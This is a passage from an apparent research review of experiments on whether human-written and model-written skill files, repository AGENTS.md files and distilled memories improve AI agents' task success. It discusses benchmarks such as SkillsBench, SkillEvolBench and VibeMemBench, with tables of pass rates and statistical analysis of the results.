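| Shortened by SkillReducer | 0.909 |
| Shortened directly by a language model | 0.866 |
| Cut off at the length limit | 0.791 |
| Low-information words removed automatically | 0.767 |
| Random sentences removed | 0.694 |

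On this sample, the original was slightly better than any shorter version. When SkillReducer did cause harm, the recurring reason was that it had moved an example out of the main file when only that example specified the expected output.

It is hard to predict which details a later task will need. Yang and colleagues tested this for factual recall by storing the same page visit as raw text, as a summary, and as a structured record with fields for the trigger, action, outcome and lesson, much like an experience document. The model that wrote the summaries and records didn't know the later questions. The summaries and records both helped less than the raw text, even with the same total context length, apparently because they had dropped the answers. This result may not carry over to procedures. In their trials on software engineering and scientific coding, even the raw text had no measurable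 effect.

Much of the disagreement over length comes from differences in how many tasks a document has to serve. A gene covers one scenario, so its writer can leave out almost everything. ACE's playbook covers a whole benchmark, where a lesson about payment apps may be useless for one task but determine whether the model succeeds at the next. Playbook entries are short and specific, like genes, and the two approaches differ mainly in how many such items the model sees at once.

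Showing the model more material can make it perform worse. ReasoningBank did worse on shopping tasks with lessons from four earlier tasks than with lessons from one, and an ACE agent that never deleted anything eventually stopped giving answers in a readable format. In SkillsBench's tests, skills with two or three modules also worked better than comprehensive documentation. On this evidence, the safest approach is to store experience in detail and show the model only the part that fits the task, as SkillReducer does with its separate files.

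The benefit of loading only part of a document depends on finding the right part. A harness that often loads the wrong file might do better with a longer document that is always in the context. None of these experiments varies both document length and retrieval quality.

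## Documents written by people, tested with and without

To test whether a document helps at all, an experimenter can run the same model in the same harness on the same task, with and without the document. Researchers call this a paired design. Like CompSkill's comparisons of two documents on the same task, it keeps differences in task difficulty from distorting the result. But an agent may still pass a task once and fail it the next time, so a reliable estimate takes many tasks, preferably with several runs of each.

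The largest paired tests use documents that people wrote or selected. These documents record what specialists already knew, so the tests measure how much good guidance can help, not whether a model can distil it from trajectories. On SkillsBench, the best known of these benchmarks, agents did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills.

### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks in eight domains, from locating earthquakes to filling in court forms, chosen from 400 submissions by 142 contributors. Each task comes with its data, a reference solution, automatic checks and at least one skill, which the contributor wrote from experience or took from a public repository. The task instructions never mention the skills. The agent is tested with a folder of skills, which it decides whether to open, and without the folder.

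Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times in each condition, for a total of 9,396 runs. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 points. Every combination improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for Z.ai's GLM 5.1, both running in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

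Models that start high have fewer failures left to fix, so Li and colleagues also report the normalised gain, which is the share of the remaining failures that the skills removed:

g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

GPT-5.5 in OpenHands went from 51.5% to 67.3%:

g = (0.673 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.158 / 0.485 ≈ 0.33

The skills removed about a third of its failures. MiniMax M2.7 gained slightly more in points, going from 18.1% to 34.9%, but its normalised gain was only 0.21. The average normalised gain over all 18 combinations was 0.255. This measure is unstable for models that start near 100%. At 95%, one extra point counts as a fifth of the remaining failures.

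The benefit varied a great deal by domain. In this table, the normalised gains follow from the domain averages.

| Domain | Tasks | No skills (%) | With skills (%) | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0 | 70.8 | 28.8 | 0.50 |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3 | 47.4 | 24.1 | 0.31 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5 | 48.4 | 18.9 | 0.27 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9 | 39.6 | 15.7 | 0.21 |
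| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 0.18 |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 12.6 | 0.21 |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6 | 49.2 | 11.6 | 0.19 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7 | 55.4 | 9.7 | 0.18 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where training data contains few examples of the required procedure, as in scientific signal processing, and least where it contains many, as in programming. This is plausible, but they didn't measure what the training data contained. Finance doesn't fit this explanation very well, because agents were worst at it without skills, yet its normalised gain was among the lowest.

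The ten tasks where skills helped most account for 7.7 points of the overall 16.6-point gain. Their pass rate rose by 67 points on average, compared with about 10 points for the other 77 tasks. Thirteen of those 77 got worse, though none by more than 7.4 points. One of the top ten tasks is to analyze hedge funds' holdings from their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. No agent solved it without the skill. The skill explained how to query the filing database, how the forms are laid out and how to compare quarters, and with it the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

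Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and tasks with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. The 44 tasks with the shortest skill texts gained about 20 points, and the five with the longest gained 0.7. Li and colleagues conclude that compact, focused skills work better than exhaustive ones. This evidence is weaker than their main result because it compares different tasks. A task that comes with five skills may involve more steps, and they didn't rerun such tasks with fewer skills.

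The harness mattered too. Three of the models ran both in OpenHands and in their developer's own harness:

| Model | Harness | No skills (%) | With skills (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8 | 52.8 | 19.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 |
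| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 |

Each model gained 4 to 7 points more from the same skills in its developer's harness than in the other one. Without skills, Gemini and Claude each scored almost the same in both harnesses, so a test without skills would not have shown most of the difference.

### How close the skills come to an answer key

If a skill contained the answer to its task, the experiment would only measure copying. Li and colleagues therefore required every skill to apply to a class of problems. An automated check rejects submissions whose skills contain filenames, constants, expected outputs or exact command sequences taken from the task. Maintainers then review the remaining submissions by hand.

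These rules keep out answers, but a skill can still fit its task very closely. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, describe a task that asks which river-gauging stations flooded, and on which days. Its three skills explain how to download water levels from the right government service, give the address of the file with the flood thresholds, and provide code for counting flood days. Together they amount to a guide to solving the task, but each would also help someone with a different question about floods, so they don't break the rule about classes of problems. Few users will have skills that match their task this well.

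Li and colleagues screened the task instructions, but not the skills, for machine-written text, so models may have helped write some of the skills. They also did not test a placebo text of the same length, and they acknowledge that part of the gain could come from the additional context.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, reran all 87 tasks with three models in each of three harnesses and also found a large benefit. The skills raised the pass rate in all nine combinations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points and by 12.8 on average. GPT-5.5 in Codex gained 11.9 points, compared with 19.7 in Li and colleagues' original study. The smaller gain is a little surprising, because Cheng and colleagues told their agents to use the skills, while Li and colleagues let theirs decide.

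On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that a skill has to suit the model and harness. In their example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex solved an exam-timetabling task in all three runs without skills. With skills that favoured integer programming, it ran out of time in all three, although GPT-5.5 solved the task every time with the same skills. This example is persuasive, but the count of 32 is not, because chance alone can produce mixed results. If every combination had a 50% chance of solving a task, with or without skills, three runs per condition would produce at least one gain and one loss among the nine combinations about 95% of the time.

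### When the agent has to find the skills

SkillsBench gives the agent the right skills. Liu and colleagues removed this advantage in stages, using 84 tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark and a collection of 34,198 public skills. Each model searched the collection itself and kept five skills per task. The table gives pass rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
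|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Benchmark's skills, agent decides | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent searches a collection that includes them | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Claude's gain shrank from 20.0 points to 3.0, and the other two models ended slightly below their baselines. The 3.0 points are about eight of Claude's 252 runs, so the gain might be chance. For Kimi and Qwen, removing the benchmark's own skills caused the largest loss among the search conditions, which suggests that good search can't make up for a library that lacks the right document.

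Claude lost most of its gain earlier, while the benchmark's skills were still in the folder. Adding other skills from the collection as distractors lowered its pass rate from 51.2% to 43.5%. Having to search for skills hurt performance further, because even the best search method Liu and colleagues tried placed only about two-thirds of the benchmark's skills in its top five results. Agents also left many useful skills unopened.

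Liu and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 command-line tasks come with no skills. The model passed 57.7% unaided and 61.4% with skills from the public collection. In a third condition, it first attempted each task with those skills, judged its own attempt without seeing the official checks, and wrote new skills for that task. A fresh agent then made the scored attempt, and the pass rate rose to 65.5%.

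The public skills as published account for only the first 3.7 points of this 7.8-point improvement. The other 4.1 came after the agent rehearsed the test task, which takes a full extra attempt and might have helped even if the agent had started with no skills. Liu and colleagues didn't test rehearsal without skills. The rewriting step also helped Kimi (from 50.6% to 56.2%) and Qwen (from 44.2% to 49.1%). But on SkillsBench without the benchmark's own skills, Claude scored 37.9% after rewriting, no better than before. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting amplifies existing useful material and doesn't create new knowledge.

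### Repository instruction files

A repository is a project's folder of code and its history. More than 60,000 public repositories now include a file called AGENTS.md, which does for other coding agents what CLAUDE.md does for Claude Code. It usually describes how the code is organised, how to run the tests and what conventions to follow. The companies that make coding agents recommend including one.

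*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026) uses 138 tasks built from real changes to 12 Python repositories whose developers had written such a file. Four agents attempted each task once with no file, once with the developers' file and once with a file generated by the agent's own model. They also attempted the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which are issues from well-known repositories that have no developer-written files. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four agents.

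| Tasks | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 tasks from repositories with their own file | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |
| 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite | 48.8 | 48.3 | – |

Developers' files raised success by 2.4 points (p = 0.21), and model-written files lowered it by 1.8 (p = 0.37). The 4.2-point difference between them was significant (p = 0.038), but it was the only significant result among four comparisons, so it is suggestive at best. Gloaguen and colleagues report this difference as 7%, apparently in relative terms. Having a stronger model write the file didn't reliably help. It raised success by about 2 points on SWE-bench Lite but lowered it by about 3 on the other tasks.

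The files changed how the agents worked much more than how often they succeeded. Agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and followed instructions about tools. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Model-written files raised the average cost by 20% to 23%, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. Overviews of the code didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner. In SkillsBench, by contrast, the cost per run fell with skills in six of the ten combinations for which Li and colleagues had prices, perhaps because an agent with a good procedure tries fewer bad ones.

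This study could have missed a modest benefit from developers' files, but probably not one as large as the 11.6 points that skills added on SkillsBench's software tasks. A p-value of 0.21 corresponds to an effect about 1.25 times its standard error, so the standard error of the estimated 2.4-point effect is roughly 2.4 / 1.25 ≈ 1.9 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −1 to +6 points. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.8 × 1.9 ≈ 5 points.

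*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) reports a smaller experiment with more repetition. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python repositories, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 tasks and two more. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of three conditions: with no file, with the developers' AGENTS.md in its context, and with a folder of topic pages to open as needed. For two of the repositories, software had generated the topic pages, which were 10 and 18 times as long as the AGENTS.md.

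| Condition | Claude Code (%) | Codex (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Developers' file always in context | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Topic pages, opened as needed | 55.6 | 52.9 |

None of these differences is significant, but the experiment had little chance of finding a significant one. In Khatri's simulations, it detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect reliably took 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also reports that the differences stay within 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. Those limits look tighter than they are, because most tasks had the same result every time, whatever the agent was given, and such tasks can't reveal a benefit. The two studies also aren't fully independent, since both include tasks from a compiler called opshin.

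Khatri's records are more useful for showing what the files do. The opshin file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with it and 1.7 times with the topic page, which had the same content for this repository. Its average working time fell by about a quarter. This finding comes from a few tasks and an analysis that Khatri hadn't planned, but the explanation, that the warning led Claude Code to run the full suite less often, is simple and believable. A file can save time without making the final code more likely to be correct.

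### Why SkillsBench shows a benefit and repository files barely do

Part of the answer is how Li and colleagues chose their tasks. They rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and asked contributors for tasks that are "significantly easier with Skills". They also used skills from the top quarter of a quality scale, with an average score of 10.1 out of 12, against 6.2 for public skills in general. A second team found the benefit again with fresh runs, so it is real for these tasks. But the 16.6-point gain is an average over high-quality skills and tasks selected partly for benefiting from skills, so it is weak evidence of what a typical skill does for a typical task. Gloaguen and colleagues took their tasks from ordinary code changes, without selecting them this way.

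Without this selection, the effects are much smaller. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, public skills changed the three models' pass rates by +3.7, +4.0 and −0.5 points. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from 98 public skills for software engineering and had a model write ten tasks for each, set in a real repository and designed to exercise what the skill covers. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every task once with the skill and once without, giving 3,920 pairs of runs. The harness loaded the full skill into the context, so agents couldn't overlook it.

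The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. The high starting point doesn't explain why the gain was so small, because even the normalised gain is only about 0.015. Han and colleagues found no significant effect for 92 of the 98 skills, a benefit for four and harm for two. At their 5% threshold, about five of the 98 would look significant by chance, so some of those six results are probably wrong. With ten tasks per skill, they could also have missed moderate effects. The overall average is much more reliable, and it rules out the idea that skills help just because of their format, since these documents had the same format as those on SkillsBench.

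Specificity is another possible explanation. An AGENTS.md file has to serve every task in its repository, whereas a SkillsBench skill covers a narrow class of problems. Cheng and colleagues tested this on the 23 tasks that come with a single skill. They replaced each task's skill with the five most relevant alternatives from public marketplaces, one at a time.

| Agent | No skill (%) | Benchmark's own skill (%) | Average of five alternatives (%) |
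|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0 | 44.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4 | 18.8 | 16.5 |

Across the three agents, the benchmark's own skills added 10.1 points and the alternatives 4.4. In one task, the agent has to put laboratory results into common units. The alternative ranked most relevant could convert between units, but only if the agent had already worked out which unit each value was in, which was the difficult part. The comparison also partly makes up for the missing placebo. In both conditions, agents received a relevant skill and an instruction to use it, so the 5.7-point difference must come from something about the benchmark's own skills. That could include how they were selected as well as how specific they are, because Li and colleagues accepted each task together with its skill.

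Han and colleagues derived every task from the skill itself and still found almost no benefit, so being on the right subject isn't enough. The document also seems to need a procedure that the agent would otherwise leave out. Their best skill covers Viper, a library for reading a program's settings. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 without the skill, and the average score rose from 59.6% to 77.3%. Agents without the skill often wrote their own code instead, which passed their own tests but failed the benchmark's.

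A skill for the testing tool Vitest shows the same thing across agents. On these tasks, an agent had to install missing software before it could run any tests. Codex with GPT-5.4-mini did this on four of the ten tasks without the skill and on all ten with it, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations of agent and model installed the software on nine or ten tasks without the skill, and the skill gave them no consistent benefit. The Bayesian account would predict this lack of benefit for agents that already follow the right procedure most of the time.

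Repository files often repeat what an agent can find elsewhere. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the effect of this overlap by deleting all other documentation from the repositories after generating the files. They used three of the four agents, omitting Claude Code to save money. Model-written files then raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. The gain is small, but it suggests that the files help more when they don't repeat other documentation. All the repositories in both studies use Python. Models know its common tools well, so files for a rarer language might help more.

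Missing information was also not the main problem in Khatri's tasks. He examined four failures in which the code came close to passing. In one, the program had to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri concludes that the agents had chosen the wrong design or implemented the right one incorrectly, and that no fact in a general guide to the repository would have prevented these failures. A document written for that class of problem might have, since "refresh the token in advance" is the kind of step that a SkillsBench skill contains.

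These explanations work together, which a rough formula makes clearer:

gain ≈ (share of runs that fail for lack of a procedure) × (chance that the document supplies it) × (chance that the agent then succeeds) − (share of runs that the document spoils)

With invented but reasonable numbers for a benchmark of selected tasks, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.17, or 17 points. For a general file in a well-documented repository, it might give 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.005, or half a point. Task selection raises the first two factors, specificity raises the second, and knowledge the agent already has or can look up lowers the first. Because the factors multiply, a low value for any one of them makes even a well-written document nearly useless.

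This may give documents distilled from trajectories an advantage over those that experts write in advance. Experts have to guess which steps an agent will leave out, and the results for public skills suggest that they often guess wrong. Records of failed runs show where the agent went wrong, although a person or model still has to work out the missing step.

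## Documents written by models, tested on new tasks

To test whether a model can turn its own attempts into advice that works on other tasks, an experimenter needs two separate sets of tasks. The model attempts the first set and writes a document about what it learned. The experimenter then freezes the document and runs the fixed model on the second set, with and without the document.

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, measure transfer with two gains. Let a(s) be the success rate with document s and a(∅) the rate without one:

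training gain = a(s) − a(∅) on the tasks used to write the document

test gain = a(s) − a(∅) on new tasks

retention = test gain − training gain

Each gain is relative to the success rate without the document on the same set of tasks, so the gains can still be compared if the new tasks are harder. If a document raises success from 40% to 60% on the training tasks and from 30% to 40% on new ones, the gains are 20 and 10 points, and retention is the second minus the first, or −10 points. In most of these studies, the new tasks are the same kind as the training tasks. For example, experimenters test a document about spreadsheets on other spreadsheets, not on court forms.

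### Writing from general knowledge

SkillsBench, where skills from human contributors raised pass rates by 16.6 points on average, also tests skills that models write themselves. Li and colleagues split this test into two sessions. In the first, the model gets the task's instructions and files, along with Anthropic's general guide to writing skills, and must write skills for this type of task without solving it. In the second, a fresh agent attempts the task with only those skills. The table gives pass rates in percent.

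| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Change (points) | Benchmark's own skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | −8.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | −11.3 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | −11.5 | 60.8 |

This experiment tests what models can write from prior knowledge. The model writes each skill without attempting the task or seeing a result, so the losses aren't evidence about learning from trajectories. The experiment also doesn't test transfer, because each skill is used on the task it was written for.

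Li and colleagues then audited a few trajectories, chosen for their extreme results. In 10 of the 12 from Codex and Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial, and writing the skill sometimes used up the trial. On one task, the writer had already produced a correct 3D file, but the trial ended while it was still working on the skill. When agents did use a skill, they could repeat its mistakes. One skill wrongly stated as fact that a scan's coordinates were in millimetres, and the agent ran its conversion script and reported a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. Even the clearest success was suspect, because the skill listed the app's faulty components and every label that the checks looked for.

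The audit makes the size of the losses hard to interpret, because a skill that an agent never opens can't lower its score. If the audited runs are typical, most of the 11-point losses for Codex and Gemini must come from something other than bad advice, such as differences between these runs and the baseline runs. Known differences include a few missing attempts, which could account for up to 1 point for Claude and GPT-5.5 and up to 3 points for Gemini. Claude also ran at a higher effort setting than in its baseline, and the maintainers later changed the check on the scan task to accept millimetres.

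In the first version of the benchmark, from February 2026, the loss was much smaller. Self-written guidance lowered the pass rate by an average of 1.3 points across five combinations of model and harness, with changes ranging from +1.4 to −5.6. In that version, the same agent wrote down relevant procedures and then solved the task. The models and tasks also changed between versions, so the new protocol may not explain the whole difference. Both versions suggest that models gain nothing from writing down what they already know, but neither gives a reliable estimate of the harm.

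### Writing from code and manuals

A model can write better documents when it has material to learn from. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillGenBench, a benchmark of 187 tasks that draw on code repositories and long documents such as manuals. The procedure each task requires is implicit in the code or scattered across the text. Six models wrote skills from this material using five methods. MiniMax-2.5 then attempted every task up to three times, and passed if any attempt succeeded. The table shows results averaged across the six models that wrote the skills.

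| Method of writing the skill | Repository tasks (%) | Document tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 13.8 | 23.4 |
| Plain prompt | 12.2 | 21.9 |
| EvoSkill | 10.8 | 23.2 |
| SkillNet | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| SkillCreator | 12.2 | 22.9 |
| Skill Seekers | 14.4 | 25.0 |

Only Skill Seekers beat the baseline on both kinds of task. The percentages imply 123 repository tasks and 64 document tasks, so its lead was only one document task and less than one repository task. The confidence interval for a single writer and method is about ±5 percentage points.

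The choice of model to write the skills mattered more than the choice of method. Averaged over the five methods, agents succeeded on 15.4% of repository tasks with skills written by Qwen3.6-Plus and 9.1% with skills written by Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) also reports that skills written by stronger models from web-browsing trajectories help weaker agents.

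Zhou and colleagues checked that each task was possible by having a model write a reference skill and refine it using the task's test results, and they reworked tasks that still failed. The low scores in the experiment came from writers that never saw any test results. The kinds of failure suggest that this feedback was important. On repository tasks, 53% of the failures came from problems with running the code or its dependencies, and on tasks about code documentation, 85% came from wrong interfaces or formats. A single attempt at the task would probably have exposed many of these errors.

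Zhou and colleagues also varied whether the writing model was given the task in advance. On repository tasks, with GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus as writers, a library written without the tasks tended to do worse than skills written for each task, and sometimes worse than no skill. A model given the task can look for the constraints it involves instead of having to predict which ones will matter.

Zhou and colleagues scored the skills with automatic checks for features such as setup instructions, strict rules and links to the source material. These scores were a poor guide to how useful the skills were. Skill Seekers had the lowest score of the five methods (44.6 out of 100), but its skills led to the most successes.

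### Writing from the agent's own attempts

In *SkillEvolBench*, Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave the writer the evidence missing from the two previous experiments. Their benchmark has 180 tasks in six environments, such as debugging code, calling APIs and scheduling. The tasks form 30 families of six, and those in each family share a procedure, such as retrieving every page of an API's results instead of only the first.

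Three tasks in each family are for learning. After the agent attempts a learning task, a separate model call receives a summary of the trajectory, along with the checker's feedback, and writes or revises a skill. Lei and colleagues then freeze the skills and test the agent on the other three tasks. The first, context shift, requires the procedure as part of a broader request. The second offers a misleading shortcut that passes shallow checks. The third, composition, requires combining the procedure with others.

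The table gives average success rates for ten models, in percent, calculated from the published results.

| What the agent had | Context shift | Misleading shortcut | Composition | All new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.3 | 43.7 | 22.0 | 34.7 |
| Skill written before any attempt | 37.0 | 37.7 | 21.7 | 32.1 |
| Skill from experience, revised only after failures | 37.0 | 38.3 | 21.0 | 32.1 |
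| Skill from experience, revised after every attempt | 40.7 | 41.0 | 23.7 | 35.1 |
| Summaries of the trajectories themselves | 42.4 | 44.7 | 25.7 | 37.6 |

Skills that the writer revised only after failures did no better than skills written without any attempt, and both averaged 2.6 points below the baseline. When the writer revised skills after every attempt, they averaged 0.4 points above the baseline, or four more successes in 900 attempts. This fits the earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues that skills helped only when their evidence included a success.

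The finished skills did help when agents repeated the learning tasks. The version revised only after failures raised success on those tasks from 40.1% to 44.1%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, success rose from 40.0% to 53.3% on the learning tasks but fell from 35.6% to 32.2% on the new ones, so a test on the learning tasks alone would have shown only the improvement.

Most of the loss came from the tasks with misleading shortcuts, where both of the weaker kinds of skill lowered scores by more than 5 points. An agent with a procedure to follow may be less likely to look for traps once it has completed the steps, though the experiment doesn't test this.

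Summaries of the trajectories worked best, with 26 more successes than the baseline in 900 attempts. Lei and colleagues conclude that distillation discards details that later tasks need. This is plausible, but the harness also retrieved summaries from the new task's own family, whereas skills from all the families in an environment shared one library. Giving the agent only the skill from the new task's family would show how much of the difference comes from distillation.

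Storing more detail in the skills didn't close the gap. In another condition, the writer had to add or update a script, reference file or other resource at every revision. The libraries grew, but self-written skills averaged 1.1 points below the baseline.

### How much of a training gain carries over

The skills in SkillEvolBench came from three attempts per family. Piao and colleagues tested five methods that revise a skill for up to 20 rounds, including SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, along with a skill that the model writes once. They used six benchmarks. Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote all the skills and solved all the tasks, and each method had no access to the test tasks until it had chosen its final skill.

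This gave 36 results. In 21 of them, the skill had improved performance on the training tasks. Five of those 21 skills kept the whole gain on new tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Piao and colleagues present the losses as evidence of overfitting, but 18 of the 21 skills still helped on new tasks.

Ten of the 36 test scores were below the baseline. Two of those came from the 21 skills that had improved in training, and eight came from the other 15. A gain on the training tasks is therefore a useful filter, even though it exaggerates the benefit. Lucky training runs would cause some exaggeration even if none of the advice were overfitted.

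In one run of SkillOpt, two edits that both raised training success had opposite effects on new tasks. The first added general checks of the output files and raised success by 2.5 points in training and 10 in testing. A later edit told the model to always create a summary file, whereas the earlier instruction was to create one when the task required it. This edit raised training success by 5 points but lowered test success by 5.

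A model that read both edits predicted that both would do harm. It was much better at comparing finished skills, ranking 108 of 126 pairs in the same order as the test results. Reading may therefore help a developer choose between finished skills, but a small edit still needs testing.

Piao and colleagues' method, Generalizable Skill Optimization, keeps only a guide on how to write skills and uses it to write a new skill for every task, much as SkillTTA does. It scored highest on all six benchmarks, 4.3 to 22.5 points above the best competitor. The comparison favours it, though, because only it could check its output and retry once at test time.

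*Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) reports a more positive result for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Its system built a library of skills from 87 tasks and then solved 22 of 30 new tasks, compared with 12 for an agent without skills. On 14 of the 30, the system found no suitable skill and wrote a new one during the test. Only the other 16 test whether saved skills transfer to new tasks, and the system solved 12 of those, compared with 7 for the agent without skills. Even if the system solved every task that the other agent solved, a difference of five tasks would give p = 0.06, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

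### Verified experience on real repositories

A weak result on new tasks can mean that the writer chose the wrong lesson or that past work contained nothing useful. *VibeMemBench* (2026) separates these possibilities by first looking for experience that demonstrably helps. It contains 111 coding tasks from 90 real repositories, with 3,634 trajectories from other tasks in the same repositories. A model turned related trajectories into short notes giving the type of bug, its root cause, the pattern of the fix and a reusable lesson.

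DeepSeek-V4-Flash then attempted each task four times without notes and four times with each candidate combination of notes. A task stayed in the benchmark only if one of the combinations raised the success rate. Five other models then received the best combination for each task, unchanged, and made four attempts per condition. Three of them also attempted the tasks with a placebo, a fixed passage of everyday sentences with no software content.

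| Model | No memory (%) | Verified notes (%) | Change (points) | 95% interval | Change with placebo (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1 | 67.1 | 0.0 | −5.6 to +5.9 | −3.4 |
| GLM-5 | 55.0 | 57.4 | +2.4 | −2.3 to +7.2 | −0.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8 | 80.4 | +3.6 | −0.9 to +8.1 | Not tested |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8 | 74.3 | +4.5 | −0.2 to +9.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.1 | 80.2 | +1.1 | −2.9 to +5.4 | Not tested |

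None of these changes, including those with the placebo, is statistically significant. The five results for the notes are more suggestive when combined, with an average gain of 2.3 points. The standard error of that average would be about 1.1 points if the five estimates were independent, but it is probably larger because the models attempted the same tasks.

The placebo results make it unlikely that added text alone explains the gains. On the three models that received both, success was 3.1 to 5.2 points higher with the notes than with the placebo. Agents also took fewer steps with the notes, but this is not good evidence that the advice saved them work, because steps also fell with the placebo. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average fell from 50.3 steps to 47.6 with the notes and to 47.1 with the placebo. For GLM-5, the placebo also produced most of the reduction.

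The benefit was so small partly because the usefulness test that every task had passed was noisy, comparing only four attempts with a note to four without. If a note does nothing and the model solves the task half the time, the attempts with the note will still beat those without it 36% of the time. With three useless notes to choose from, at least one will beat the baseline 60% of the time. Some of the "verified" notes therefore probably passed by chance. Notes that did help DeepSeek-V4-Flash also might not help a model that makes different mistakes.

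The conditions were also more favourable than in ordinary use. The writer saw the description of the new task, though not its solution, and could choose the lesson to suit it. When four existing memory systems had to extract and retrieve experience from the same history, 11 of the 12 combinations of system and model did worse than the model without memory. Across all 12, the changes ranged from −5.5 to +2.0 points. According to the benchmark's own analysis, the systems usually found relevant history but supplied it in a poor form.

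### Whether correcting a failure makes a better memory

Most of these experiments don't address how to use a failed attempt that the agent later repaired. *After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) compares two versions of the same experience. One stops at the original failure, and the other continues through feedback from a simulated user until the repair is accepted. An agent then attempts a different task, either with one of these versions or starting fresh.

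They used 100 pairs of tasks from ThinkingBox, a benchmark of insurance and consulting workflows, and 100 pairs from APEX, which covers banking, law and consulting. For APEX, they tested the memory with and without the files left by the earlier attempt. The table gives the number of successes out of 100.

| Setting and form of memory | Fresh start | Original failure | Corrected attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
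| ThinkingBox, full history | 42 | 23 | 67 |
| ThinkingBox, distilled skill | 42 | 35 | 64 |
| APEX with files, full history | 44 | 42 | 41 |
| APEX with files, distilled skill | 44 | 39 | 42 |
| APEX without files, full history | 47 | 45 | 45 |
| APEX without files, distilled skill | 47 | 44 | 45 |

On ThinkingBox, correcting the full history gained 44 points over the original failure. But the failed history had itself lowered success by 19 points, so the gain over a fresh start is 25:

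67 − 23 = (42 − 23) + (67 − 42) = 19 + 25

The individual tasks show the same split. The agent failed 46 tasks with the flawed history but succeeded on them with the corrected one. It had also succeeded on 22 of those tasks with a fresh start, so for those the correction only undid the damage from the flawed history.

The distinction also changes which form of memory looks best. Correction improved the full history by 44 points and the distilled skill by 29, but the corrected versions ended only 3 points apart. The full history gained more mostly because it did so badly before correction.

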